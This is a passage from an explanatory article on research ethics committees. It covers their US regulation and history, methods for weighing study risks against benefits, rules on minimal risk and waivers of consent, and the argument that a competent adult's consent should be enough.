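# Research ethics committees as a safeguard when individual consent is not enough

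## What research ethics committees are and why they were added to consent

A research ethics committee is a group of people who must approve a study on human beings before it starts. Its members read the protocol (the study's written plan), judge whether the risks are acceptable, and check what the researchers intend to tell participants. They can approve the study, require changes or refuse it, and they can refuse it even if every prospective participant would agree to take part. Each person who joins an approved study must normally also give informed consent, a voluntary agreement to take part after being told the study's purpose, procedures, risks and alternatives.

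In the United States, an ethics committee is called an institutional review board (IRB). Most of an IRB's work follows from one federal regulation, the Common Rule, which covers research that participating federal agencies conduct or fund. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, applies very similar rules to the trials it oversees, whoever funds them.

### One study before a board

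Suppose a physician at a university hospital has a federal grant to test whether a higher dose of a familiar blood thinner prevents second heart attacks. The study would randomly assign four hundred patients to take either the usual dose or the higher one for two years. The physician sends the hospital's IRB the protocol and a draft consent form.

The amount of scrutiny depends on the kind of study. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) distinguishes between exempt research, expedited review and review by the full board. Exempt research includes ordinary teaching methods, taste tests of wholesome food, brief and harmless tasks such as solving puzzles against background noise, and surveys that either record no identities or could not harm anyone if the answers were disclosed. An anonymous questionnaire about the heart patients'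 diets would be exempt.

Expedited review is for studies that are on a list HHS maintains and carry no more than minimal risk. Minimal risk means that the expected harm or discomfort is no more likely or severe than in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. A study that needed only a small blood sample from healthy adults would normally qualify. The chair or one experienced member can review the application alone and can approve the study or require changes, but only the full board can refuse it.

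Too much blood thinner can cause serious bleeding, so the heart trial goes to the full board. A majority of the members must attend, including at least one non-scientist, and approval requires a majority of those present. A pharmacist might point out that the protocol has no rule for taking a patient off the higher dose when bleeding starts. A lay member might complain that the consent form doesn't mention bleeding until page nine. The board would probably require the physician to fix both problems before approving the trial. It must give its decision in writing, and if it refuses a study, it must state its reasons and let the researcher respond.

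The board keeps its authority after approving the trial. It reviews the trial at least once a year until only data analysis or follow-up that is part of ordinary care remains. Studies that qualify for expedited review normally don't need this annual review. The physician must report unexpected problems promptly and may not change the protocol without the board's agreement, except to remove an immediate hazard. Board members can observe consent conversations or send someone else to do so. The board can suspend or withdraw its approval if researchers ignore its conditions or participants suffer unexpected serious harm.

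Approval and consent are separate requirements. The board cannot consent on a patient's behalf, and four hundred willing patients cannot authorise a trial that the board has turned down. Hospital officials may block a study that the board approved, but they may not approve one that it has not approved. The bioethicists Emanuel, Wendler and Grady hold that consent is necessary in most clinical research but that "in no case is it sufficient".

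A board may waive consent for a study if it finds that the study carries no more than minimal risk, that the researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver, and that the waiver will not harm the participants' rights or welfare. A study of thousands of old medical records is a typical candidate. Participants cannot waive the board's review. They also cannot sign away their right to sue for negligence, because the Common Rule bars consent forms that release the researchers or the hospital from that liability.

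### Who sits on a board

An IRB has at least five members with varying backgrounds, including at least one whose main concerns are scientific and one whose main concerns are not. HHS advises institutions to classify members by whether their training, background and occupation incline them to view research as a scientist would, so a lawyer or a member of the clergy could fill the non-scientist's seat. At least one member must have no tie to the institution, personally or through immediate family. The FDA's version of the rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), also forbids a board whose members all belong to one profession.

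Members with a conflict of interest in a study must stay out of its review, except to answer the board's questions. The board may invite outside specialists to help with a subject its members do not know well, but the specialists cannot vote. A board that regularly reviews research on children, prisoners or people with impaired capacity to decide must consider adding someone with experience working with them.

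These are low minimums. The Common Rule allows one person to be both the non-scientist and the unaffiliated member. The non-scientist must be present for a vote, but the unaffiliated member need not be. On a board of five, three people make a quorum, and two of them can approve a study.

Many IRBs belong to the hospital or university whose research they review, but an institution can also rely on an outside board, including a commercial IRB, which is run as a business and charges for its reviews. For most federally funded studies with several American sites, the institutions must use a single IRB whose decision covers every site.

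### From Nuremberg to the 1966 policy

The requirement for consent came before ethics committees. During the Second World War, Nazi researchers experimented on prisoners against their will, in one case to measure how long a person could survive in ice water. In 1947, the judges who tried some of those researchers at Nuremberg drew up ten principles for medical experiments, now called the Nuremberg Code. The National Academies' *Regulatory History*, an account by the US scientific advisory body, lists among them voluntary consent, the minimisation of harm, and benefits that outweigh the risks. The Code made researchers responsible for meeting these requirements and set up no committee to check on them. Requiring consent was the obvious remedy for researchers who had never asked their victims' permission, but it offers less protection to a patient who agrees because a trusted doctor is asking.

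Group review in American research began at the Clinical Center, the research hospital of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency. NIH's *Group Consideration of Clinical Research Procedures Deviating from Accepted Medical Practice* (1953) left primary responsibility with the principal investigator, the scientist in charge of a study. Most projects needed no central review, but non-standard or unusually hazardous procedures did, even if someone elsewhere had already used the technique without known harm. NIH counted as hazards both danger to a person's life or well-being and the loss of a chance of cure when researchers withheld or delayed an established treatment. A committee in each institute examined the reasons for the procedure and whether it was ethical, then advised the institute's director to approve it, refuse it or refer it to the hospital's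 medical board.

This policy addressed the weakness of relying on one researcher's judgement. NIH presented group review as help for the investigator and still required consent. For an unusually hazardous procedure, the patient had to sign a statement showing an understanding of the dangers. The policy also barred staff from experimenting on themselves without written permission from the director of NIH. Even a scientist who fully understood the hazard and freely accepted it needed someone else's agreement, which is hard to explain if the only purpose of review is to make up for ignorance.

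Outside the Clinical Center, American law still relied on consent and on physicians' willingness to ask for it. Congressional hearings revealed that doctors commonly gave patients samples of experimental drugs without telling them the drugs were experimental. After the thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative caused severe birth defects, Congress amended the drug laws in 1962 to require consent in tests of experimental drugs. But physicians could skip consent if they judged it infeasible or against the patient's interest, so the protection depended on the people it was meant to restrain. In 1963, researchers at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in New York injected poor, elderly patients with live cancer cells without their consent.

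Reports of this kind led the US Public Health Service, NIH's parent agency, to require in February 1966 that every institution receiving its research grants set up a committee to review the research. By December the surgeon general had made clear that the policy covered behavioural and social studies as well as medicine. The reviewers were to be the investigator's colleagues, or "institutional associates" in the policy's words, as quoted in the National Academies' *Preserving Public Trust* (2001). The policy was a response to researchers' failure to restrain themselves, since they had kept running studies like the cancer-cell injections after two decades of codes telling them not to.

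It is unclear how new the committees were. According to *Preserving Public Trust*, few research institutions had any system for protecting participants by the 1960s. But in 1973 the sociologist Bernard Barber and colleagues published a survey of 300 institutions with biomedical committees, which found that 70 per cent of the committees predated the 1966 requirement. Perhaps many committees existed but did little, since 34 per cent of those in the survey had never changed or rejected a project.

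### Beecher's paper

Four months after the Public Health Service issued its policy, Henry Beecher, a leading anaesthetist and Harvard professor, published "Ethics and Clinical Research" in *The New England Journal of Medicine*. The paper described 22 studies by reputable American researchers that he considered unethical. Harvard Magazine's *Brief life of Henry Knowles Beecher, anesthetist and late-blooming ethicist* (2017) recounts that in some of these studies, researchers withheld effective treatment, gave hepatitis to disabled children or injected live cancer cells.

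*Laying ethical foundations for clinical research*, by Harkness, Lederer and Wikler, traces the paper to a talk that Beecher gave to journalists in the spring of 1965, in which he presented 18 examples of ethical breaches. He told them that such breaches were "by no means rare, but are almost, one fears, universal". Some colleagues were furious that he had spoken publicly. Beecher added 32 more examples and sent the manuscript to the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, which rejected it. Only two of the 50 studies mentioned consent. The version that was eventually published elsewhere kept 22 of them, and Beecher withheld the researchers' names because he feared they would be prosecuted.

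Beecher had selected these cases because they were bad, so they could not show how common bad studies were. *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* reports that he also reviewed 100 consecutive studies on people, published in 1964 in what he called "an excellent journal", and judged that 12 raised serious ethical concerns. One man's reading of published articles is a rough measure, but it made it difficult to blame unethical research on a few rogue researchers.

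Beecher's paper helped bring about federal rules that he did not much want. Harkness and colleagues point out that Beecher thought consent a necessary ideal but doubted that researchers could obtain it "in any fully informed sense". He did not favour review committees either, and trusted instead in a conscientious, compassionate and responsible investigator. His own evidence gave little support for that trust, since it described 22 investigators who had failed to meet this standard, most of them at distinguished institutions. American lawmakers did not adopt his conclusion.

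### Tuskegee and the National Research Act

In 1932 the Public Health Service began to follow about 400 poor Black sharecroppers with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, to see how the disease progressed without treatment. According to *Historical Perspectives on Ethical and Regulatory Aspects of Human Participants Research*, the men did not know they were in a study or had syphilis, and most thought the clinic was treating them for "bad blood". They received free examinations, meals and burial insurance. *Evolution of informed consent in research* adds that the researchers first planned on six months. The treatments of the 1930s were toxic and worked poorly, but penicillin had proved effective by 1945, and the researchers still withheld it. The study ran for some 40 years, until the journalist Jean Heller exposed it in July 1972.

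In a second scandal of those years, researchers at the Willowbrook State School in New York deliberately infected intellectually disabled children with hepatitis between 1956 and 1972. The parents had consented, but they had hardly any choice. The National Academies explain that the research wing was the only part of the school with places available, and a child could enter it only if the parents consented to the study.

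Neither case is a simple argument for committees, because an ethics committee had reviewed the Willowbrook study and Tuskegee had apparently also gone through some such review. Neither study stopped until the press reported it. But the two scandals did discredit a loose arrangement in which review rested on one agency's grant policy and institutions applied that policy as they saw fit.

In 1973 Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a stronger safeguard than local review, a national board with power over all federally funded research on people. The proposal did not get enough support, which is partly why Congress settled on local review. Kennedy turned to the bill that became the National Research Act of July 1974. The act endorsed new regulations from the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, the predecessor of HHS, under which the department would fund research on people only if a local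 committee had approved it first. The act also created a national commission to examine the system and identify its underlying principles.

### The Belmont Report

The commission published its principles in April 1979 in *The Belmont Report*, named after the conference centre where its members had met for four days in 1976. The three principles are respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves and protecting those who are less able. Beneficence is the duty to avoid harm and to maximise the balance of benefit over harm. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits from it. The commission's example of injustice was Tuskegee, where researchers used poor rural Black men to study a disease that affects all kinds of people.

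In practice, respect for persons requires informed consent, beneficence requires weighing risks and benefits, and justice requires selecting participants fairly. This partly explains why the commission did not leave everything to consent. A patient deciding whether to join the blood-thinner trial can consider their own reasons, but they cannot tell from their own bed whether the recruiters have approached only the poorest wards.

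The commission also divided consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. The Tuskegee men lacked the information, and the Willowbrook parents had limited freedom to refuse. Prisoners were a harder case because respect for persons seems to require letting them volunteer like anyone else, but prison life may pressure them into studies they would refuse outside. The report calls this a dilemma and does not resolve it.

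### The Declaration of Helsinki

Meanwhile, the World Medical Association (WMA), which represents doctors from many countries, adopted its own international rules, the Declaration of Helsinki, in 1964. Beecher preferred it to the Nuremberg Code, which he found rigid and legalistic. The first version relied largely on the physician's conscience and the patient's consent. Under the 1975 revision, researchers were also to send their protocols to an independent committee for comment and guidance. *The clinical investigator-subject relationship* quotes the revision as saying that the interest of science and society "should never take precedence" over the well-being of the subject.

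Later revisions required researchers to get the committee's approval, rather than just its comments, before they begin. The most recent revision was in October 2024. The drafting group proposed replacing "subjects" with "participants" throughout, out of respect for the people concerned, in the WMA's *Declaration of Helsinki 2022-2024 Revisions* (2024).

Committees were appearing outside the United States by the early 1970s. *50 years of the first ethics commission in Germany* reports that the country's first, at the University of Ulm, was working on a trial basis before October 1972. Its guidelines required valid consent and also forbade experiments that researchers would not perform on relatives, friends and themselves. The second rule tests the researcher's sincerity, which a participant is badly placed to judge.

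### The Common Rule

In 1979 the department proposed extending review under the American regulations to all research on people at any institution it funded. Social scientists protested that they would need a board's permission to interview public officials or even to work in historical archives. The final rules of 1981 were narrower and covered only research that the department itself sponsored. They also created the exempt categories, which still include the diet questionnaire. The head of the office that drafted the rules later cited an estimate that they exempted up to 80 per cent of the social and behavioural research the department funded.

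This meant that a participant's protection depended on which agency funded the study. According to AmeriCorps (2022), a federal volunteering agency that was then proposing to adopt the current text, a presidential commission recommended a shared set of rules in 1981, and 15 other agencies joined HHS in adopting one ten years later. It is called the Common Rule because the agencies share it.

HHS and the other agencies revised the rule in January 2017, partly to address a problem with consent known since the 1970s. The national commission had sponsored a survey of boards at 61 institutions in that decade, which found that almost all the changes boards made to consent procedures concerned the forms, and that the altered forms were no easier to read than the others. The revised rule requires a consent form to open with a short, focused account of the main reasons for and against joining, so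 a lay member can now cite the regulation if a form doesn't mention a major risk, such as bleeding, until page nine.

### The other safeguards around a trial

An ethics committee is one of several parties that protect participants. According to SACHRP (2023), the committee that advises the US health secretary on research protections, the others include the investigators and their staff, the institution's officials, the sponsors who pay for trials, the government and the participants themselves.

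The investigator is closest to the patient. In the blood-thinner trial, the physician or a member of the physician's team explains the study, notices an unexpected bruise, and stops the drug. The IRB learns of most problems only because these people report them, so the system still needs Beecher's responsible investigator, even though it no longer relies on him alone.

A data and safety monitoring board is a small group of experts, usually including a statistician, who examine a trial's results as they accumulate. Neither the investigator nor the IRB is well placed to do this. In many trials neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking which dose, so they can learn little from an individual bleed. The board can compare the groups, and its members can recommend stopping early if the higher dose is causing far more bleeding or is clearly saving lives. Not every study has such a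 board. The Common Rule requires only that the IRB check, where appropriate, that the protocol provides adequately for monitoring the data to keep participants safe.

Before a new drug is tested in people in the United States, the sponsor must apply to the FDA, whose scientists review the laboratory and animal evidence and can put the trial on hold. The FDA also inspects investigators and IRBs, and it can disqualify either from the research it regulates. The Office for Human Research Protections, part of HHS, oversees federally funded research and can suspend an institution's permission to conduct it. In July 2001, the office halted nearly all research at Johns Hopkins University after a healthy young woman died in a study connected with asthma medication.

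## How a committee decides whether a study's risks are acceptable

An IRB can approve only studies that meet every criterion in 45 CFR 46.111, a section of the Common Rule. The table below lists the criteria in the order of the official text, HHS's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021). The last column is for a hypothetical case of perfect consent, in which every participant understands the study completely and chooses freely.

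| Criterion | What the board must find | Needed even with perfect consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Minimised risk | Researchers use sound methods, avoid unnecessary risks and, where appropriate, rely on procedures that patients are having anyway | Yes |
| Reasonable risk | The risks are reasonable in relation to any benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge | Yes |
| Fair selection | Researchers choose participants equitably, given the study's purpose and setting | Yes |
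| Consent | Researchers will seek informed consent from each participant or a legal representative, unless the board waives it | No, it concerns consent itself |
| Record of consent | Researchers will document consent, unless the board waives the paperwork | No, it concerns consent itself |
| Safety monitoring | Where appropriate, researchers have an adequate plan for monitoring the data to keep participants safe | Yes |
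| Privacy | Where appropriate, researchers protect participants' privacy and keep their data confidential | Yes |
| Extra safeguards | Researchers have added protections for participants who are vulnerable to coercion or undue influence | Partly |

Most of the board's work would therefore remain even if consent never failed. A patient keen to help might agree to an extra scan that answers no scientific question, and the board would still have to remove it. Safety monitoring would still be needed because it deals with information that doesn't exist when the patient signs the form. The extra safeguards are partly about consent, since they mainly protect people who may find it hard to refuse, such as prisoners, but the board must also consider those people's welfare.

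The University of Nevada, Reno's policy *DHHS Regulations*, updated in August 2026, allows the university's IRB to adapt these criteria for minimal-risk studies that no federal agency conducts, funds or regulates.

### What the board leaves out

When the committee compares risks with benefits, it ignores the risks of any treatment that participants would receive anyway. A trial that compares two standard operations may therefore count as low-risk research even if both operations are dangerous.

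HHS also tells boards not to count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy, as risks. Suppose economists want to interview people on a job-training scheme, and their results might persuade a legislature to close it. The board must consider whether a leak of the interviews could embarrass the interviewees, but it should not count the harm to future jobseekers who would lose the training. The Justice Department's version of the rule in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations contains the same instruction.

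The instruction may be meant to stop a board from blocking a study because its members dislike the likely conclusion. But it also means that the board counts the importance of the knowledge in a study's favour without counting the damage someone might later do with it. The board would have no grounds under this criterion to object to a study that posed little danger to its volunteers but produced findings that were easy to misuse.

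### Working through a protocol

The Common Rule doesn't define "reasonable". In 2001 the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, which advised the US president, complained that boards had no clear criteria for judging whether risks were reasonable (recounted in Bernabe, van Thiel and colleagues, 2012, *The risk-benefit task of research ethics committees*). Bioethicists have since proposed several methods, which share most of their early steps.

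The committee first considers the study's purpose. In *Risk-Benefit Judgments in Clinical Research*, a course for researchers at NIH, Wendler discusses social value before risk, because a study that cannot produce useful knowledge cannot justify harming anyone.

The board then lists the procedures that participants will undergo. *The Merits of Procedure-Level Risk-Benefit Assessment* argues that the conventional approach to judging a protocol can miss risks that bring participants no compensating benefit. A promising drug can make a whole trial look beneficial for patients and distract reviewers from a dangerous test that does nothing for them. Almost every treatment trial includes some procedures that don't benefit participants. *Does benefit justify research with children?* gives the example of a painkiller trial in children with cancer, which might include X-rays or scans that have no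 bearing on the children's care.

For each procedure, the committee estimates how likely each harm is and how severe it would be. It may have good figures for a common test, but it has little or no direct evidence from people for the first trials of a new drug. *Ten Questions for Ethics Committees Evaluating the Strength of Evidence* describes a framework called PATH for these early trials. Reviewers break the drug's expected action in the body into steps and ask how well the laboratory and animal evidence supports each one.

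Next the board looks for risks that researchers can avoid. For example, researchers might exclude patients who bleed easily, or use tissue left over from an operation instead of taking more. The board then compares the remaining risks with the benefits to participants and the value of the knowledge the study could produce.

Bernabe and colleagues think this procedure mixes up separate tasks. They would have the sponsor's experts first set out the possible harms and benefits. The committee would then weigh these against explicit criteria, examine proposals for reducing the risks, and decide. They suggest that reviewers give each consideration a numerical weight and score the alternatives, so that members can see where they disagree. This would help when two members draw opposite conclusions from the same side effects. It seems less useful for obvious waste, since a committee can remove a duplicate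 blood test without a scoring system. They reply that a member who calls a test unnecessary has already weighed it without explaining how.

### An invented trial with a biopsy

Suppose a company wants to compare a new drug for chronic liver disease with the standard one, and randomly assigns 100 adult patients to take one or the other. After six months, every participant has a liver biopsy, in which a doctor removes a little tissue with a needle. The researchers will use the biopsies to learn how each drug affects scarring, but nobody will use the results to treat the patients.

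For each person, the biopsy carries a 1 in 200 chance of serious bleeding and a 1 in 10,000 chance of death. The expected harms for the whole trial are:

- serious bleeds: 100 × 1/200 = 0.5
- deaths: 100 × 1/10,000 = 0.01

If researchers ran a hundred trials like this one, they should expect about 50 serious bleeds and one death. In a single trial, the chance of at least one serious bleed is 1 − (199/200)¹⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent, and the chance of at least one death is about 1 per cent.

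The expected harm across a trial can change while the risk to each patient stays the same. If the researchers could answer their question with 40 biopsies, the expected number of serious bleeds would fall to 0.2, but each patient who had a biopsy would still face a 1 in 200 chance of a serious bleed. A board that wants to minimise risk should therefore ask how many people need the biopsy as well as how safely the doctors can do it.

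### Component analysis

Charles Weijer and Paul Miller's method, component analysis, divides a study's procedures into therapeutic and non-therapeutic ones. A procedure is therapeutic if there is good reason to believe it may directly benefit participants. The committee applies a different test to each type of procedure, and may not use the benefits of one procedure to justify the risks of another.

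Because the liver drug is therapeutic, the board would first ask whether there is clinical equipoise, which means honest disagreement among experts about which treatment is better. It would then ask whether giving the drug is consistent with competent medical care, and whether its risks are reasonable given the potential benefits to the patients taking it. The drug would pass if liver specialists are divided between the two drugs and the side effects are tolerable, but not if nearly all of them already think the new drug is worse, even if many patients volunteer.

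The biopsy is non-therapeutic, so the board would ask whether the researchers have minimised its risks, whether it fits a sound scientific design, and whether its risks are reasonable in relation to the knowledge it should produce. If a harmless scan could measure scarring equally well, the board would reject the biopsy. If only a biopsy could measure it well enough, the board would have to decide whether the knowledge is worth an expected 0.5 serious bleeds and 0.01 deaths. For vulnerable participants, component analysis would also limit the biopsy's risk to a minor increase over minimal risk.

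To use this method, a committee must be able to sort the procedures. *Ethical issues posed by cluster randomized trials in health research* says this is generally easy when researchers treat individuals, but that it is unclear how the method applies to cluster trials, in which researchers assign whole groups, such as villages or clinics, to different treatments.

### The net risks test

David Wendler and Franklin Miller object that the line between therapeutic and non-therapeutic procedures is unclear even in ordinary trials, and that boards don't need to draw it. Under their alternative, the net risks test, a board assesses every procedure in the same way. Once the researchers have minimised a procedure's risks, the board asks whether its potential benefits to participants make up for the risks that remain. If they don't, the shortfall is a net risk, and the board must decide whether that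 risk is low enough and whether the procedure's social value justifies it. Finally, the board adds up the net risks of all the procedures and checks that the total is not excessive.

The board would compare the liver drug with patients' alternatives, including the standard drug and no treatment. If the new drug looks at least as good for them as any of these, it poses no net risk. The biopsy offers patients no benefit, so all of its risk is net risk. Here the two methods lead to much the same question, and neither provides a number that would settle it.

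Component analysis and the net risks test differ more over the drug. Suppose the evidence suggests that the new drug is slightly worse for patients than the standard one, but researchers have a good scientific reason to study it. Under component analysis, the lack of equipoise rules out the study. Under the net risks test, the board could still approve it if the disadvantage to patients were small and the knowledge valuable enough.

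The underlying dispute is whether a doctor who runs a trial owes participants the same care as any other patient. Weijer and Paul Miller tie component analysis to a duty of care. In *Refuting the Net Risks Test* (2007), they argue that their rivals' net risks test fails to protect participants, allow research to proceed, or explain how a physician may offer patients a place in a trial. Franklin Miller and Howard Brody took a different view in 2003. According to *Uncertainty and novel clinical trial designs in oncology*, they held that researchers should avoid exposing participants to excessive risk and make sure participants understand that they are volunteering for an experiment rather than receiving personalised care.

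There is also disagreement about whether the drug's benefits can justify the biopsy's risks. In a later version of the net risks test, by Annette Rid and Wendler, the board asks whether the benefits of other procedures justify a procedure's net risks. If the new drug were much better than anything else available, its benefits might then help to justify the biopsy. Component analysis forbids that argument, with good reason, since a researcher could otherwise attach a dangerous test to an attractive drug and rely on sick people to accept the package. The reply is that the board has already removed unnecessary procedures by this stage, and that a patient who gains more from the drug than they risk from the biopsy is still better off for joining.

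The net risks test has a clear advantage when a study includes many small burdens, because it ends by adding up the net risks of all the procedures. In component analysis, as Bernabe and colleagues describe it, a study passes once each component has passed. But six scans and four biopsies might be too much for one person even if each procedure would be acceptable alone.

### Comparing research with other activities

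Rid, Emanuel and Wendler (2010), in *Evaluating the Risks of Clinical Research*, complained that review boards had only intuition to guide them, and that intuitive judgements of risk are subject to well-documented biases. They proposed a four-step method called the systematic evaluation of research risks. Reviewers list a procedure's potential harms, place each on a seven-level scale of severity, and estimate how likely it is. They then compare that likelihood with the chance of equally severe harm in a suitable non-research activity that people already accept.

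Suppose the liver board compares the biopsy with volunteer mountain rescue, and a year of rescue work carries a 1 in 500 chance of an injury as severe as a serious bleed and a 1 in 5,000 chance of death. The biopsy is then half as likely to cause death, but two and a half times as likely to cause serious harm short of death. The board can now see that the problem is the risk of bleeding, but its members still have to decide whether the lower chance of death makes up for it. They also need a reason to compare one biopsy with a year of rescue work rather than a single weekend.

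The method is less helpful for the drug because it measures only risk. The board could compare the new drug's side effects with those of the standard drug, but it would need another method to decide whether better control of the disease justified the new drug's side effects.

The result depends heavily on which activity is used for comparison. *Assessing Risk Thresholds in Controlled Human Infection Models (CHIM)*, a paper on studies that deliberately infect volunteers, mentions walking, cooking and blood tests as possible benchmarks. The biopsy would presumably seem much riskier when compared with cooking than with mountain rescue.

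Steel (2026) argues in *When Is Social Value Proportionate to Research Risks?* that the risks of an acceptable activity may be well below the highest level that would be acceptable. Living kidney donation is a common benchmark, but it would still be acceptable if hospital infections made it slightly riskier. A board that treated the current risk of donation as the maximum would therefore reject some research that it should allow. Steel concedes, however, that comparisons with accepted activities may be the only available way to find an upper limit on the risk to one person.

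### Putting a value on knowledge

A committee has to judge whether the risk to each person is too high and, separately, whether the knowledge justifies the risk. The best-developed test for the second judgment, from Rid and Wendler, is whether a fully informed, impartial judge would endorse the study. Steel points out that this test rules out bias and favouritism but doesn't explain how the judge would decide.

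Steel proposes taking the phrase "risk-benefit ratio" literally:

ratio = expected net harm to participants' health ÷ expected net benefit to other people's health

If the ratio is below one, the study is expected to do more good than harm. Steel argues that this is enough for informed adult volunteers, provided the study also meets the other ethical requirements, including a separate limit on the risk to each person.

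Steel applies this to a trial that deliberately infected volunteers with the coronavirus. It had 36 participants, and one estimate put the risk of death for young, healthy people at 0.0025 per cent, which gives 0.0009 expected deaths. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in the first two years of the pandemic. An early trial with even a 1 in 300 million chance of preventing 2 per cent of those deaths would have saved an expected 0.001 lives, so the ratio of expected deaths to expected lives saved would have been below one.

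The liver biopsy carries 0.01 expected deaths. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a discovery that saves 20 lives amounts to 0.02 expected lives saved, so the ratio of expected deaths to expected lives saved would be 0.5. The board would also have to convert the 0.5 expected serious bleeds into an equivalent number of deaths, which would raise the ratio.

Steel accepts that sound research on common conditions will pass this test easily, because millions of people have the disease, and expects more difficulty with rare diseases, where few people stand to benefit. The weak point is the estimate of the benefit. Steel admits that calculating it properly for one trial would be a significant research project in itself, so a board would usually have to rely on the hopes of the people who want to run the trial. A board would also get an answer that favors the trial too much if it counted millions of future beneficiaries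 but followed the instruction to ignore long-range harms. The ratio is still useful for showing what a researcher must believe to call the biopsy worthwhile.

Steel does not think a board should reject a worthwhile study just because a better one is possible. The board sees one protocol at a time and cannot order anyone to run the better study, whereas a large funder can compare proposals and move its money.

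### What counts as minimal risk

Whether a study poses only minimal risk affects whether it qualifies for lighter review, whether it may include children, and whether the board may waive consent. The Common Rule defines minimal risk as no greater than the risks of daily life or routine examinations, but it doesn't specify whose daily life or whose examinations.

If a committee compares a study's risks with those of the participants' own daily lives, it can approve riskier research on people who already live in danger. Wendler (2006), in *Three Steps to Protecting Pediatric Research Participants from Excessive Risks*, notes that this standard would seem to let researchers expose children in war zones to enormous risks for the benefit of others. South African guidelines avoid the problem by referring to daily life in a stable society. Comparing a study's risks with those of participants' routine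 examinations raises a similar problem. Some patients with liver disease have biopsies as part of their care, but it would be strange to conclude that a biopsy is therefore a minimal risk for them. Wendler argues that a committee should compare the risks to children in a study with the risks that average children face. Frequent medical tests can also make research more dangerous, since a child who already gives a lot of blood is more likely to become anaemic if researchers take extra.

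One way to fix this is to specify healthy people, as HHS does in its separate definition for research on prisoners, but that can make the standard very strict. Wendler points out that in the American guidelines of the time, routine check-ups for healthy children consisted mostly of measurements such as height, weight and hearing, and the only invasive test was a heel prick at birth. Almost any procedure that offered a child no benefit would exceed that level of risk. *A Defense of The-Risks-of-Daily-Life* grants that routine examinations give boards clear guidance but argues that they are a poor moral standard.

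The European Union's rules for what it calls low-intervention trials use normal clinical practice as the baseline, rather than daily life. The extra tests in these trials may add no more than minimal risk compared with that practice.

The American wording has survived partly because people fear that a replacement would be worse. *Overcoming burdens in the regulation of clinical research in children* reports on a conference whose participants agreed that the definition was ambiguous and knew of evidence that boards applied it inconsistently. They still advised against changing it because a more precise rule might be inflexible and trying to write one could become political.

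### Limits for children and adults

Under the HHS rules, the permitted risk to a child depends on whether the child may benefit. A study that poses no more than minimal risk can go ahead if it meets the usual criteria and the researchers make adequate arrangements to seek the parents' permission and the child's own agreement. If a procedure carries more risk but may directly benefit the child, the benefit must justify the risk, and the balance of benefit to risk must be at least as good as that of the alternatives.

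The limit is tighter if the procedure offers the child no benefit. The risk may then be only a minor increase over minimal risk, and the procedure must be likely to yield vitally important knowledge about the child's own disorder or condition. It must also be reasonably similar to what children with that condition already go through. A child's medical history can help meet this similarity requirement, though on Wendler's view it cannot make a dangerous procedure count as minimal risk. Both parents must normally agree, whereas one parent's agreement may be enough for the studies in the previous paragraph.

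If the liver trial enrolled children, its biopsy could hardly count as minimal risk, and a board might well decide that a 1 in 200 chance of serious bleeding was more than a minor increase. HHS doesn't define a minor increase, so the members would have to judge. If they decided against the biopsy, HHS could fund it only through a special procedure for research on serious problems affecting children, which requires HHS to consult experts and let the public comment.

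Segal and Wendler (2024), in *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks*, report that research regulations around the world set no maximum risk for consenting adults, although most committees regard some risks as too high. It is disputed whether committees should treat any risk as too high for these adults. In the United States, the risks of a study involving prisoners must also be in line with those that volunteers outside prison would accept.

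The liver board therefore cannot look up a maximum chance of death and compare it with 1 in 10,000. To refuse the biopsy, it has to explain why the risk is avoidable, or unreasonable in relation to what the researchers might learn.

### When a board may waive consent

Minimal risk is only one of the usual conditions for waiving consent. If researchers want to use data or samples that identify people, they must also show that they could not practicably do the research with anonymous ones. Where appropriate, they must give participants relevant information afterwards.

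Suppose the liver researchers also want to study the old medical records of 20,000 patients, many of whom have moved or died. The board might waive consent if the researchers protected the records well and explained why they needed the names. It could not waive consent for the biopsy, however valuable the results might be. It also could not waive consent for storing or reusing a patient's identifiable records if that patient had already refused a request for broad consent to future research.

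*Waiver of informed consent in clinical research*, a review published in March 2025, found the minimal-risk condition in every guideline it examined. But American rules have exceptions. A board can waive consent without finding that the risk is minimal when state or local officials conduct or must approve a study of a public benefit programme, such as a study of changes to how it pays for services. The study must still be impracticable without the waiver, and the board must judge its risks reasonable. Separate rules allow some emergency research on patients with life-threatening conditions who cannot consent in time.

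A board can also waive the signature but still require researchers to ask for consent. In an interview study of people who use illegal drugs, for example, the signed form might be the only record linking a participant to the study, and a leak might be the main risk. The researchers would still explain the study and ask each person to agree, and anyone who wanted a signed form could have one.

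## The view that a competent adult's consent is enough

If the board in the liver trial refused the biopsy to protect patients who understood the risk of bleeding and still wanted to take part, that would be hard paternalism. Hard paternalism means interfering with an informed, voluntary choice for the chooser's own good. John Stuart Mill objected to any such interference because he held that society may exercise power over an adult against their will only to prevent harm to others. Medicine has largely accepted this for ordinary care, where a competent patient may refuse even a life-saving operation.

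In 2004, three British academics, Edwards, Kirchin and Huxtable, applied the objection to ethics committees. They begin with the deaths of Jesse Gelsinger, a patient in a gene therapy trial, and Ellen Roche, a healthy volunteer in an asthma experiment, and ask readers to imagine that both had given fully informed consent. The philosopher Julian Savulescu had argued that a committee must still judge whether the expected harm to such people is reasonable. Edwards and colleagues think the volunteers should make that judgement themselves.

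### The argument of Edwards and colleagues

Defenders of this view argue that competent people know best which risks are reasonable for them, because that depends on facts about their lives that a committee never sees, such as whether they have dependants or a terminal illness. A parent of young children might sensibly turn down a study's liver biopsy, while a retired patient whose brother died of the disease being studied might sensibly accept it. A committee that refuses to allow the biopsy makes the same choice for both.

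The next premise is that committees don't assess anyone's competence. Under the English legal test described in the paper, a person is competent to decide if they can take in, retain and believe the relevant information and weigh it to reach a choice. Researchers apply this test because they meet the volunteers. A committee therefore has no basis for saying that anyone who accepts a large risk must be incompetent. The paper recognises that researchers have a conflict of interest here, so it would let a committee demand a detailed assessment of everyone who wants to join an especially dangerous study. It doesn't regard this as hard paternalism, since anyone who passes can still take part.

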